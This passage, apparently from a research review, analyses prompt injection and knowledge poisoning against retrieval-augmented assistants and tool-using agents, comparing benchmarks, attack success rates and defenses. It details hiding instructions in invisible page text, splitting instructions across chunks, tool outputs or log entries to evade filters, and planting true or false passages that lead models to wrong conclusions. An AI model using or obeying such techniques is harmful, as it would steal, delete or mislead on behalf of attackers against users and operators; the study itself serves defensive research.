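Guo and Wei's *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* looks more closely at disguise. Their benchmark, OpenRAG-Soc, contains 6,200 pages in the style of social media posts. The pages carry instructions in five places: page elements that the browser doesn't display, text positioned off the screen, image descriptions ("alt text"), labels for screen readers (ARIA) and zero-width characters, which take up no visible space. The pipeline includes an actual search and passes five chunks to the model by default. These are the attack success rates in percent:

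| Where the instruction is | No defense | Sanitized | Unicode normalized | All defenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden page elements | 34.0 | 12.3 | 33.1 | 5.0 |
| Off-screen text | 30.1 | 9.8 | 29.3 | 4.6 |
| Image descriptions | 27.8 | 11.1 | 27.0 | 4.8 |
| Screen-reader labels | 9.6 | 9.3 | 9.4 | 5.1 |
| Zero-width characters | 23.2 | 23.0 | 7.8 | 4.2 |
| Average | 24.9 | 13.1 | 21.3 | 4.7 |

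Sanitizing strips hidden elements and risky attributes from the page's code. Unicode normalization removes zero-width characters and replaces lookalike letters with ordinary ones. Each defense works mainly against the trick it targets, so an operator needs both. Together they lowered the share of questions the system could answer by only about two percentage points. The full set of defenses also requires the model to cite a retrieved passage for every sentence of its answer.

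A defender can remove hidden text because ordinary readers don't need it, but neither cleaning step can safely delete visible sentences. Visible commands made up 49% of the attacks that still succeeded after the defenses, so plain injection was the largest remaining problem here, even though it is the lowest tier by effort. The citation rule helped most with these commands, reducing their success by 78%.

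Guo and Wei also tested fixed and adaptive attacks on 2,350 real web pages. The adaptive attacks raised the success rate by about a quarter in each case, from 22.7% to 28.9% without a defense and from 4.3% to 5.4% with all defenses. Guo and Wei describe the adaptive attack only as a red-team set of prompts, which may be much weaker than text revised against each defense.

### PIArena and revised attacks

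*PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested several kinds of attack on the same 1,700 samples from 13 datasets, with four attacker goals: inserting a phishing link, promoting a product, falsely telling the user that access is blocked, and faking a system failure. The "direct" attack inserts the attacker's instruction unchanged. The "combined" attack adds several well-known handwritten tricks, such as a false statement that the user's task is already complete.

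In the adaptive attack, a language model rewrites the instruction in ten styles and tries each version. If they all fail, it revises them based on the response, making the text subtler if the defense caught it and more forceful if the target model didn't follow it. Most of the styles disguise the instruction, for example as an editor's correction or a configuration block, so the attack relies on disguise as well as feedback.

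One of the ten styles, the fragmented one, scatters short notes through a document. Each note is disguised as reference metadata, and the notes convey the instruction only when read together. The test puts the whole document directly into the prompt, so it doesn't measure whether a retriever would return all the pieces. The published averages pool all ten styles, so they can't show how well this one works.

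The table gives average results in percent, with Qwen3-4B as the default target model. "Usefulness" is the average score on users' tasks without an attack.

| Defense | Method | Usefulness | Direct | Combined | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74 | 56 | 72 | 99 |
| PISanitizer | Removes suspect text | 74 | 11 | 4 | 86 |
| DataFilter | Removes suspect text | 63 | 37 | 22 | 58 |
| PromptArmor | Removes suspect text | 74 | 50 | 58 | 92 |
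| SecAlign++ | Trains the model to ignore injections | 58 | 4 | 7 | 21 |
| DataSentinel | Detects and rejects | 55 | 26 | 12 | 45 |
| PromptGuard | Detects and rejects | 66 | 30 | 25 | 92 |
| PIGuard | Detects and rejects | 72 | 27 | 22 | 79 |
| AttentionTracker | Detects and rejects | 15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Without a defense, the combined attack succeeds more often than the direct one, and the adaptive attack succeeds most often. Against five of the eight defenses, however, the direct attack succeeds more often than the combined one, probably because those defenses detect the well-known tricks that the combined attack uses. AttentionTracker stops nearly every attack but also makes the system almost useless.

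Much of the adaptive attack's strength comes from the ten styles. Geng and colleagues also adapted PAIR and TAP, two older methods that use a language model to revise attacks based on feedback. On one set of questions without a defense, these succeeded 87% and 85% of the time, compared with 86% for the direct attack. With PISanitizer as the defense, both succeeded only 5% of the time, while the attack with the ten styles succeeded 85% of the time. In another test, that attack needed fewer than two rounds on average against six of seven defenses, so the initial rewriting was often enough.

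More access doesn't guarantee more success. Without a defense, GCG, which uses the target model's gradients, succeeded on 63% of a set of news summaries, while the direct attack succeeded on 80%. PIGuard, a detector, cut GCG to 2% but the direct attack only to 54%. With SecAlign++, which trains the model to resist injections, GCG reached 86% and the direct attack 20%. GCG's optimized text is apparently easier for a detector to catch but can still get around what the model learned in training.

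Knowledge poisoning falls outside these tiers, and the same defenses do much worse against it. With PISanitizer in place, direct injections succeeded on 10% of questions from Natural Questions, while planted false information succeeded on 67%. The strength of a poisoning attack also depends on the model it targets. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) compared five attacks that each plant a single document, and none was the strongest on all eight models tested.

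### Why the success rates don't share an axis

Without defenses, the average attack success rates in these benchmarks are 73.2% for Ramakrishnan and Balaji, 24.9% for Guo and Wei, and 56% to 99% for Geng and colleagues. Guo and Wei's attacks had to get through retrieval first, whereas the other two studies supplied the hostile text directly, so the lower figure doesn't show that hidden web text is the weakest attack. Guo and Wei also say they used one prompt throughout, which tells the model not to follow instructions in retrieved text, so even their "undefended" system seems to have had some protection.

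An attack's success rate can depend as much on the model as on the type of attack. In one of Geng and colleagues' tests, the direct attack succeeded 31% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 92% against GPT-4o. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) reports that, of the same 15 poisoning scenarios, seven (46.7%) succeeded on GPT-5.3 and 14 (93.3%) on Llama 4.

Adaptive attacks also get more attempts. Geng and colleagues count a success if any version of the text works on a given sample, but the direct attack has only one version. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance, ten attempts would have a $1-0.7^{10}$, or about 97%, chance of at least one success, even if the text never improved. Counting any success is a fair measure of the risk from an attacker who can keep trying, such as the outsider with access to a public chatbot, but it overstates the risk from someone who can send one email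 and never sees the result.

The studies also measure success differently. Guo and Wei combine pattern checks with a small classifier. Geng and colleagues use a language model as the judge, the same small Qwen model that is their default target and generates the adaptive attacks. They checked 100 random judgments by hand and found 98% correct, so judging errors probably explain little of the gap.

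A fair comparison of tiers would keep the pipeline, model, objective and number of attempts the same and change one dimension of the attack at a time. The tests by Geng and colleagues come closest, but they leave out retrieval, so they can't measure how much optimizing an injection for retrieval helps or how often the pieces of a fragmented injection reach the prompt together.

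## Instructions split across chunks

A fragmented injection has to meet three conditions: no single piece states the instruction, every necessary piece reaches the same prompt, and the model combines the pieces and acts on the result. The outsider at the help desk might try this with two tickets, one containing his phone number and the other describing what to do with employees who can't log in. Neither ticket would tell the assistant to send anyone to him, so the assistant would have to connect the two itself.

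Several other cases can look like a deliberately split instruction in the store. A chunk boundary may cut an ordinary instruction in two, but the attacker wrote it whole, and the cut usually hinders the attack. An attacker who plants five copies of a complete instruction is relying on repetition, since the model needs only one of them. The two-part texts of Chang and colleagues aren't split instructions either, because one part contains the whole instruction. Pieces that contain misleading claims but no instruction form a split-knowledge attack, which is a type of knowledge poisoning.

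OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* uses the broader term "payload splitting" and gives the example of a résumé with scattered prompts that together make a model recommend the candidate. A screening model normally reads the whole résumé, so all the pieces reach the prompt, but in a RAG system the retriever has to select each piece from the store.

### What a filter sees when it reads chunks singly

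A filter that scores each chunk separately can miss a fragmented injection because no single chunk contains the whole instruction. A stricter filter may not help much, since a fragment often looks like ordinary help-desk text, such as a phone number or advice on failed logins.

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the problem in *PromptLocate* using 30 products from a collection of Amazon reviews. They gave each product seven genuine reviews and three consecutive fake ones, which together contained an injected prompt meant to make a model's summary complain of poor quality. The injection worked for 9 products with the handwritten Combined Attack and for 17 with the optimized Neural Exec. The researchers then tried to find the fake reviews with DataSentinel, a detector trained on whole documents, and with a version they had retrained on partial ones.

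| Detector | Combined Attack: genuine reviews flagged | Combined Attack: fake reviews missed | Neural Exec: genuine reviews flagged | Neural Exec: fake reviews missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, one review at a time | 60% | 69% | 19% | 82% |
| Retrained, one review at a time | 44% | 32% | 68% | 64% |
| Retrained, reviews in groups | 1% | 2% | 0% | 4% |

The standard detector did no better than guessing when it checked reviews one at a time. With the Combined Attack, it flagged 31% of the fake reviews and 60% of the genuine ones. The group method joins the reviews in order, finds the shortest run of reviews, starting from the first, that the detector flags, and marks the last review in that run as fake. It then sets that review aside and repeats the search. A further step searches for nearby text that doesn't fit with the genuine reviews.

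The miss rates for single reviews probably overstate how many attacks would get past a filter. Even with a 69% miss rate, the detector caught about one fake review in three, and removing one piece could be enough to break the instruction. Part of the injected prompt was material for the model to work on rather than a command, and Jia and colleagues found that detectors of this kind tend to miss such text anyway. The arrangement was easy for the group method because the three pieces were next to each other and all ten reviews were already in the prompt.

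Mehta, Selvanayagam and colleagues (2026), in *FragBench*, found a similar pattern when the attacker is the user. Their benchmark splits 24 real cyberattack campaigns into harmless-looking requests spread over separate sessions. A judge that reads one request at a time performed close to chance because they rewrote the requests to get past it. Detectors that compare activity across sessions reached F1 scores between 0.88 and 0.96, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms.

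### The odds of retrieving every piece

As a made-up example, suppose the retriever returns each of two pieces for 60% of the questions the attacker cares about. If the retrievals are independent, it returns both pieces for 36% of those questions (0.6 × 0.6). Each additional piece multiplies that figure by another 0.6, whereas the attacker gets another chance by adding a copy of a complete instruction.

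| Number of planted texts | All pieces of a split instruction | At least one copy of a whole instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 36% | 84% |
| 3 | 22% | 94% |
| 4 | 13% | 97% |

Independence is a poor assumption here, because both pieces have to match the same question. Suppose half of the questions fit the planted texts closely, and the retriever returns each piece 90% of the time for those questions and 30% of the time for the rest. Each piece is still retrieved 60% of the time on average, but both are now retrieved for (0.9² + 0.3²)/2 = 45% of the questions. With those 60% averages, the chance of retrieving both must be between 20% and 60%, whatever the correlation.

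The retriever's design can add to the correlation. *Reducing Redundancy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Chunk Filtering* (2026) notes that overlapping chunks repeat text and cause one query to retrieve several similar chunks. Pieces in neighboring chunks would therefore tend to arrive together. Some systems also match the question against a small unit of text and then give the model a larger one. Sentence-window retrieval adds the sentences around a match, and parent-document retrieval adds the larger section or document that contains it. *Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes both as separating the unit of retrieval from the context for the answer. In such a system, one matching piece can bring in another that would not have been retrieved by itself, so a filter should inspect the expanded text, not just the matching chunk.

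A small k works against the attacker, because the pieces compete for places with one another as well as with legitimate chunks. If the attacker needs $n$ pieces $p_1,\dots,p_n$, and $n$ is no larger than $k$, they all enter the top-k exactly when

$$\min_i\,\text{sim}(E(q),E(p_i))>s_{k-n+1}(q)$$

The other pieces take up n − 1 places, so the lowest-scoring one has to beat a better legitimate chunk than a single planted text would. With the scores from the earlier VPN example, the thresholds are as follows:

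| k | Score a whole instruction must beat | Score the weaker of two pieces must beat |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.81 | Both can't fit |

At k = 5, the threshold rises by only 0.02. The greater difficulty is that two texts have to clear it, and each must resemble the question on its own. The bare instructions that Chang and colleagues planted never reached the top five, and a bare half-instruction has no obvious advantage over them. A reranker that passes on only a few chunks imposes the same kind of limit, using its own scores.

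An attacker could keep the pieces close enough to share a chunk so that they are retrieved together, but a filter would then process them together too. Splitting the pieces across chunks hides the instruction from the filter but makes it harder to retrieve in full.

Agents that search repeatedly ease this trade-off because they can hold one piece in memory until another arrives. With the 5% chance per search used earlier, two independent pieces turn up in the same search 0.25% of the time. Over ten independent searches, an agent that keeps everything it reads has about a 16% chance of collecting both, compared with 40% for a single text. Ten searches therefore make a split instruction about 64 times as likely to arrive in full, compared with about 8 times for a whole one.

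### A test on tool-using agents

Even if all the fragments are retrieved, the attack fails unless the model combines them. *Divide and Inject*, published in September 2026, tested whether agents would do this. Its attack places two fragments and a cue in long content that an agent reads through its tools. Neither fragment contains the full instruction, and the cue is an instruction to combine them that doesn't mention an action, a target or any data. An automated search runs the target agent repeatedly and revises the fragments and the cue based on how far each attempt got.

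The attacker in this study can run the target setup up to 129 times for each attack and see every tool call and the final result, but can't change the user's request, the system prompt or the model.

The researchers tested seven models on email, GitHub and Slack. For each service, they paired each of three ordinary user tasks with each of nine attack objectives, three each for stealing data, damaging someone's reputation and deleting data. This made 27 pairs per service and 81 per model. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the objective, which GPT-4o judged from the agent's tool calls and the state of the service afterward.

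The table gives attack success rates in percent. The adaptive attack with a whole instruction used the same search and number of attempts as the fragmented one. In the adaptive fragmented attack, 8,000 tokens of unrelated filler text surrounded and separated the fragments, except where the table lists 16,000.

| Model | Fragments, no adaptation | Whole instruction, adaptive | Fragments, adaptive | Separate tool outputs | Separate tool outputs, 16,000 tokens |
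|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.5 | 56.8 | 58.0 | 70.4 | 59.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3.7 | 46.9 | 65.4 | 55.6 | 77.8 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 0.0 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 4.9 | 9.9 | 71.6 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 3.7 | 54.3 | 61.7 | 85.2 | 96.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.6 | 37.0 | 91.4 | 37.0 | 44.4 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 7.4 | 23.5 | 72.8 | 33.3 | 51.9 |
| Average | 5.1 | 32.8 | 61.4 | 40.7 | 47.6 |

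The jump from 5.1% to 61.4% partly reflects the number of attempts, since the attack without adaptation could not revise its text. It is better to compare 61.4% with the 32.8% for the adaptive attack that kept the instruction whole. This comparison shows that splitting an instruction can make an agent more likely to act on it, even when there is no filter to evade.

That advantage varies widely by model and service. On GPT-4.1, it is only one more success out of 81, while on Qwen the success rate rises sevenfold. On Ministral, the older TAP method succeeded 84.0% of the time, more than the fragmented attack did with any amount of filler when both fragments were in the same content. The fragmented attack led by 38 percentage points on email and 39 on Slack, but by only 8.5 on GitHub. For stealing data from GitHub, the whole instruction did better, with an average success rate of 66.7% against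 55.6% for the fragmented attack.

Randomness in the search explains little of the overall gap. The researchers repeated the search three times on four of the models, and the fragmented attack's results had standard deviations of 0.7 to 3.8 points. The agents completed the user's own task in 49.4% of the attacked cases, and the failures in the rest would have given many users some reason to notice a problem.

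### Filler, fragments and the cue

*Divide and Inject* compared whole and split instructions, with and without filler, to find out what made the attack work. It ran a separate search for each combination. It used the four models on which the fragmented attack had gained the most, so the highest figure here is above the average for all seven.

| | No filler | 8,000 tokens of filler |
|---|---|---|
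| Whole instruction | 29.3% | 25.3% |
| Fragments and cue | 0.0% | 75.3% |

Filler made the whole instruction slightly less effective, but the split instruction never worked without filler. The paper cites earlier work by Fu and colleagues, who found that models may comply with a harmful request pieced together from a long text even when they refuse the same request stated directly. That could explain why fragments work better than a whole instruction, but not why they fail completely when close together. Perhaps fragments placed side by side with a cue look like an obvious trick, though the study didn't test this.

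The amount of filler mattered much less than its presence. Across all seven models, the success rate was 54.1% with 2,000 tokens of filler, 56.4% with 4,000, 61.4% with 8,000 and 60.8% with 16,000. The study reports no results between zero and 2,000 tokens, the range where most single chunks fall.

Another test took attacks that had already succeeded and replaced some of their pieces with neutral text of the same length. The cue alone never worked. The cue and one fragment succeeded between 0% and 29.3% of the time, depending on the model, the service and which fragment remained. Some fragments evidently revealed enough for the agent to guess the rest, so the condition that no piece states the instruction held only in a narrow sense for those attacks. The result is mostly encouraging for defenders, because removing one fragment stopped at least 70% of the successful attacks in every combination.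 But the researchers don't report how often the intact attacks succeeded when rerun, and an agent's behavior varies between runs, so part of the drop may be chance.

The tests with separate tool outputs are the closest the study comes to RAG, because the agent had to combine text from different sources. However, the researchers also repeated each fragment three times within its output and added a short opening primer that encouraged the agent to keep track of related information, so they caution that the result doesn't isolate the effect of separating the fragments. With 8,000 tokens, separation coincided with a drop from 71.6% to 3.7% on Qwen but a rise from 61.7% to 85.2% on Ministral.

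*Divide and Inject* tested no defenses and left them to future work, so its results don't show how often a split instruction gets past a filter. Evading filters is the usual reason for expecting attackers to split instructions.

### Split entries in security logs

The pieces of a split instruction can reach the model together much more easily through security logs. Servers record text that visitors supply, such as a requested web address or a login name, so an outsider can write to a company's logs by using its website. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) lists six kinds of log field that an attacker can control this way. These fields are often short, which gives an attacker another reason to split an instruction.

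In *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied models that summarize logs and sort alerts for security staff. Their benchmark has 12,847 log entries, including 2,569 adversarial ones that an attacker would use to hide activity, raise false alarms, extract information or take over the model's output. The attacks succeeded 83.4% of the time on average against three commercial models without defenses.

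In a variant called Context Stitching, the attacker spreads the instruction over several entries so that a filter with no memory of earlier entries won't recognize it. This attack succeeded 76.4% of the time. If the two figures cover the same models and goals, splitting the instruction lowered the success rate by only 7 percentage points. A small drop would make sense, because an assistant summarizing an hour of logs reads neighboring entries together, and none of them has to outrank a legitimate document.

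These rates may not hold for other models or wordings. *Poisoning the Watchtower* found that plain commands to ignore earlier instructions, planted in logs, no longer work on current models. Karanjai and colleagues also report that combining filtering, prompt hardening and output checks reduced attack success by 90.4%, leaving 8.4% of attacks successful. These overall figures don't measure how well the combination handled stitched attacks.

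### From tool outputs to a chunked store

No published study appears to have planted the parts of an instruction in separate chunks, run an ordinary top-k retriever, and measured how often it returned all the parts and the model followed the instruction. The evidence from agents and logs suggests that some models will combine the parts, but it doesn't cover retrieval.

A chunker would split up the text used in *Divide and Inject*. Chen and colleagues report that Google's Agent Search limits chunks to 500 tokens by default, and that its RAG Engine uses 1,024 tokens with an overlap of 256. An 8,000-token document would become 11 chunks with the RAG Engine's settings and 21 with the 512 tokens and 25% overlap that Microsoft recommends. Most of these chunks would contain only filler. The retriever would have to pick out the few that contain the fragments and the cue, and the cue is an especially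 poor match for any question because it names no subject.

Legitimate chunks might serve as the filler. Five chunks of 512 tokens total 2,560 tokens, a little more than the shortest filler that worked. But the attacker wouldn't control how many appeared between the fragments. The system would also decide the order of the chunks, often by relevance, whereas the cue in the study always came after the fragments it referred to.

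The attacker's access is another difference. Someone who files a support ticket can't run the company's assistant 129 times and inspect its tool calls, and a public chatbot would show them only its answers. The objectives in the study were also actions, such as sending or deleting something, which a RAG assistant that only writes answers can't perform. These results don't show whether getting such an assistant to include a phone number in its answer would be easier or harder.

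A rough calculation shows how well the pieces would need to do in retrieval. A split instruction beats a whole one when

$$\frac{P(\text{all pieces retrieved})}{P(\text{whole instruction retrieved})}>\frac{P(\text{whole instruction followed})}{P(\text{split instruction followed})}$$

If agents follow a whole instruction 32.8% of the time and fragments in separate tool outputs 47.6% of the time, the right-hand side is about 0.69. A retriever that returns a whole instruction for 60% of questions would then have to return all the pieces for more than about 41% for splitting to work better. In the invented example, the figure was 36% for two independent pieces, which is too low, and 45% for correlated pieces, which is just enough. A filter that removed half of the whole instructions and none of the pieces would lower the requirement to about 21%. The 32.8% and 47.6% rates come from agents whose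 tools delivered the planted text directly, after a search that few outsiders could run, so a real attacker would probably need the retriever to return all the pieces more often than these thresholds suggest.

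## False conclusions built from passages that are each harmless

In a split-knowledge attack, the attacker plants text that leads the model to a false conclusion when it reads several passages together, though each passage may be true. This differs from splitting an instruction into pieces, which must still combine to tell the model to do something, however small they are. A split-knowledge attack contains no instruction.

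Suppose an employee asks the help desk's AI assistant whether the VPN will work on Friday. It retrieves a wiki page that says the VPN runs from the Hartley data center, and a notice that Hartley will have no power on Friday. Both are correct, and the natural conclusion is that the VPN will be down. That conclusion is wrong because a backup site takes over whenever Hartley goes offline, which neither passage mentions. An attacker who wanted employees to expect an outage might only need to add the notice, since the wiki page was already there.

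Using two true passages to lead a model to a false conclusion is knowledge poisoning, and it would work even if the model ignored every instruction in the documents. A fact-checker reading each passage separately would approve both, and deleting either would remove true information from the document store.

### A definition and a test

Dahal and Xiong (2026) named the attack in *TopoGuard*. In their example, one passage places Boeing's main facilities in Seattle and another calls Seattle a hub for drug trafficking, and the model may then link Boeing to the drug trade. The passages don't support that link, so the model would have to reason badly to make it. In the VPN example, the model reasons sensibly from incomplete information. A better model should therefore resist the Boeing pair but might still be misled by the VPN pair.

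Their formal definition requires that each group of passages be harmless by itself, that the groups together appear to answer the question, and that the groups be only weakly similar to each other. An attack doesn't need to meet the last condition, which describes what their detector looks for. The two VPN passages, for example, both concern Hartley and might be quite similar.

A follow-up by the same researchers has a more useful criterion. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, remove passages from the prompt and ask the question again. Let $A$ be the legitimate passage that the attack relies on, $B$ the planted one and $H$ everything else the system retrieved. Let $T$ be 1 if the answer contains the attacker's false claim and 0 if it doesn't. The attack depends on composition when

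$$T(A+B+H)=1\quad\text{and}\quad T(A+H)=T(B+H)=T(H)=0$$

If the false answer survives the removal of $A$, the planted passage didn't need it. The same idea works for two planted passages.

### Fifty test cases

To show that split knowledge can mislead a model, Dahal and Xiong had GPT-4o mini write 50 questions, each with a correct answer, a false answer and two sets of three short documents. One set supported the correct answer. In the other, one document introduced the subject without giving the correct answer, a second described the false answer, and a third overlapped in topic with both. They gave Llama 3 8B one set at a time and told it to answer only from the documents.

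The model answered 48 of the 50 questions correctly from the legitimate documents. From the attack documents, it gave the false answer to 17 questions (34%, 95% confidence interval 21% to 47%) and declined to answer 18.

These numbers probably overstate the danger. The attack documents replaced the legitimate ones, so the model never saw the correct answer and the false one was the obvious candidate. In a working system, the planted text would usually compete with pages that answer the question correctly. Dahal and Xiong also counted any response that contained the false answer, even if the model mentioned it only to reject it. They didn't use a retriever. They also didn't test removing documents one at a time, so the document describing the false answer might have been enough on its own. They state that every document was accurate, but a language model wrote them all.

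### Looking for a gap between topics

TopoGuard is also the name of their defense. It splits the retrieved documents into sentences, embeds each sentence and links it to the four most similar ones, with stronger links for greater similarity. Sentences that belong to one line of reasoning should form a single well-connected graph, while an attack that joins unrelated subjects should leave two clusters with weak links between them. The basic score is

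$$s=1-\min(\lambda_2,1)$$

where $\lambda_2$ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's normalized Laplacian, a matrix calculated from the link strengths. This eigenvalue is zero when the graph falls into two unconnected parts, and it grows as the links between the parts get stronger. A high score therefore suggests an attack.

The theory behind the score uses conductance, written $\phi$, which runs from 0 for a disconnected graph to 1 for a fully connected one. Conductance is hard to compute, but Cheeger's inequality ties it to the eigenvalue:

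$$\frac{\phi^2}{2}\le\lambda_2\le 2\phi$$

If every attack had a conductance of at most 0.02, its eigenvalue would be at most 0.04. If every legitimate set of documents had a conductance of at least 0.4, its eigenvalue would be at least 0.08, and a threshold of 0.06 would separate the two perfectly. But real embeddings are noisy, and Dahal and Xiong concede that their bound on the effect of noise is heuristic. The attacker can also design attacks that don't have low conductance.

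For the main test, they took questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, a dataset whose questions need two to four steps across more distant subjects. For each question, they replaced one of the two supporting documents with an unconnected one. The table shows the percentage of altered sets each detector caught when its threshold was set to flag about 1% of legitimate sets. In the last column, the replacement came from the same subject area as the remaining document.

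| Detector | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | HotpotQA, same subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 1.5 | 1.3 | Not reported |
| Average similarity of sentences | 20.1 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| TopoGuard, eigenvalue | 26.6 | 5.7 | 1.3 |
| TopoGuard, eigenvalue and shared names | 32.6 | 5.6 | 1.4 |
| TopoGuard, modularity | 35.1 | 7.3 | 0.0 |

Modularity measures how cleanly a graph divides into communities. The paper's main claim is that TopoGuard catches 21 times as many attacks as Llama Guard 2. This comparison means little because Llama Guard, Meta's content-moderation model, looks for unsafe material, and these documents don't contain any. Even averaging the similarity between sentences catches 20.1% of the attacks.

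Legitimate questions in MuSiQue also often join distant subjects, so the detectors have little basis for distinguishing attacks from them. The detectors catch almost no attacks when the replacement document stays on the subject. An attacker would have good reason to stay on the subject, because that helps a document get retrieved.

False alarms would be a problem even on HotpotQA. Suppose a system handles a million queries a day and one in 10,000 meets an attack. A detector with 32.6% recall would catch about 33 of the 100 attacks and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so roughly one alert in 300 would be real. Dahal and Xiong suggest milder responses than blocking, such as searching again or sending flagged queries to a slower checker.

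Nobody checked whether the altered sets misled a model, so the table measures how well the detectors spot a mismatched document rather than a confirmed attack. In the follow-up, Dahal and Xiong ran three graph scores of this kind on 27 split-knowledge texts that had produced the false answer, and the scores flagged none of them.

### InceptionRAG

*InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher success rates with two planted passages. The first gives the false answer for a similar subject, and the second states that this subject and the one in the question have the same answer. In the paper's example, the first passage states that Argentina won the 2016 Olympic tournament, and the second states that the same team won both that tournament and the 2018 World Cup. The model can then deduce that Argentina won the World Cup.

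The deduction is valid, but both premises are false. Unlike in the VPN example, a fact-checker with good sources could reject either passage alone. The passages are harmless only in the sense that neither states the final false claim.

Zhang and colleagues planted both passages in stores of millions of documents. For each question, the system retrieved ten passages and gave them to Gemini 2.0 Flash. The table shows the attack's success rate, in percent, alongside those of three earlier attacks that also used two planted passages. The filter is AVFilter, which looks for passages that receive an abnormal share of the model's attention.

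| Attack | Natural Questions | With filter | HotpotQA | With filter | MS MARCO | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions (PIA) | 55.3 | 9.2 | 80.0 | 13.6 | 38.3 | 20.4 |
| HijackRAG | 42.0 | 11.3 | 49.2 | 15.8 | 41.0 | 13.0 |
| PoisonedRAG | 32.3 | 16.7 | 76.2 | 49.0 | 51.3 | 36.7 |
| InceptionRAG | 88.0 | 72.3 | 90.3 | 75.3 | 83.3 | 60.0 |

InceptionRAG has its widest margin over the best earlier attack on Natural Questions, where it reached 72.3% against 16.7%. With the filter on, its lead is 26 percentage points on HotpotQA and 23 on MS MARCO. A different filter, RAGDefender, cut InceptionRAG to between 24% and 42%.

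The retriever returned both passages for 95% to 100% of questions, because each passage repeats the expected question in its heading. Retrieval was therefore less of an obstacle here than it seemed to be for a split instruction. Repeating the question also weakens the claim that each passage looks unrelated to it.

The false premises account for only part of InceptionRAG's success. Each passage ends with an optimized suffix that either presents the text as authoritative or pushes the model to connect the two claims. Without the suffixes, the success rate fell to 42% on Natural Questions, 66% on HotpotQA and 40% on MS MARCO. The last two rates are lower than PoisonedRAG's. After a shared search that takes 4,000 calls to the target model, the attacker can also try up to 25 versions per question and see the system's answer each time. InceptionRAG therefore combines split knowledge, claims of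 authority, something close to an instruction, and adaptive search.

The model might not always need to combine the two passages, because one of them contains both the user's question and the false answer, much like a PoisonedRAG text. The main ablation tests don't rule this out, since they change the suffixes and the number of copies but always keep at least one of each passage. On MS MARCO, planting five copies of the passage with the false answer instead of one raised the success rate from 84% to 97%, so repetition also helps.

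A defense called HODOR comes closest to a removal test. It has the model answer from each passage separately, then takes a majority vote. This reduced the attack's success on every dataset, but it doesn't show that the attack depends on combining passages, because eight legitimate passages could outvote two planted ones even if each planted passage worked alone. HODOR also made the system noticeably less accurate on ordinary HotpotQA questions, which require the model to combine passages.

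### Are better reasoners easier to fool?

On Natural Questions, InceptionRAG succeeded 88% of the time against Gemini 2.0 Flash and 46% against Llama 2 7B. Zhang and colleagues conclude that larger models are more vulnerable because they are better at combining pieces of evidence. This is plausible for an attack built on a valid deduction, but the models differ in developer, age and training as well as size, and a larger model may also respond more readily to the suffixes.

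Dahal and Xiong found no such trend in a closer comparison. In their split-knowledge test, Llama 3 8B produced seven answers that depended on composition, and the newer Llama 3.1 70B produced none. Yet when nothing was planted, the 70B model matched the correct answer about twice as often (111 of 311 questions, against 53). Seven cases are too few to establish the opposite trend, so the effect of model size is still unclear.

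### Five documents with the same message

*Micro-Collaborative Poisoning* (Pereira, Maia and Praça, 2026) spreads its influence more thinly, planting five short documents per question. Each is about 120 words long, and roughly 19 to 29 of those words support a false answer. One document, for example, frames the facts selectively, another takes the false answer for granted, and a third states it briefly.

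They tested 108 combinations of dataset, retriever, number of retrieved passages, database setup and model, and used regression to estimate the average effect of each choice on the attack success rate. Retrieving five passages instead of two raised the rate by 7.6 percentage points. Adding a second, clean copy of the database lowered it by 8.4 points, but poisoning that copy too raised it by 11.0 points, more than canceling the reduction. Switching from Llama 4 Scout to OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b raised it by 8.8 points, partly because gpt-oss-120b declined to answer less often.

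Pereira and colleagues attribute the attack's success to weak signals that accumulate across documents. That could be right, but the regression doesn't show it. Retrieving more passages also makes it more likely that the single most explicit document reaches the prompt, and they didn't test the documents one at a time.

Their evidence for stealth is also weak. They scored each document with their own formula, which gives the most points for stating the false answer and fewer for instructions and claims of authority. The attack limits how much of each document can support the false answer, so a low score is almost guaranteed. A test with an independent filter would be more informative.

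Even if the signals do accumulate, all five documents support the same conclusion, and none supplies a premise that another lacks. The two Hartley passages, by contrast, state different facts.

### Removing passages one at a time

Dahal and Xiong applied their removal test to PoisonedRAG on 100 questions each from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, with five retrieved passages and Llama 3 8B. With five planted passages per question, the model gave the false answer to 92 of the Natural Questions items. They then gave the model each planted passage without the other four, and in 91 of the 92 cases at least one was enough to produce the false answer. On HotpotQA, one was enough in all 96 cases. With the larger Llama model, one was enough in all 95 cases.

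This result is expected, since Zou and colleagues designed PoisonedRAG so that each text would work alone. It shows that an attack can plant several passages without being compositional, but it isn't evidence of how other attacks work.

Repetition still made PoisonedRAG more effective. With one planted passage per question instead of five, the false answer appeared for 64 of the Natural Questions and 60 of the HotpotQA ones. At least on HotpotQA, five planted passages filled every place in the prompt and left no legitimate text to contradict them. This also left detectors that look for unusual differences among retrieval scores with no legitimate passages for comparison. Two such detectors caught 59 of the 60 successful HotpotQA attacks that used one planted passage and none of the 96 that used five.

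Dahal and Xiong ran the split-knowledge test on 311 HotpotQA questions. For each question, they planted one passage written to produce a false answer only when combined with a legitimate passage already in the store. They tried two retrievers, Contriever and BGE.

| Retriever and model | False answer appeared | Planted passage was enough alone | Both passages needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever, Llama 3 8B | 27 | 17 | 7 |
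| BGE, Llama 3 8B | 18 | 12 | 2 |
| Contriever, Llama 3.1 70B | 18 | 14 | 0 |

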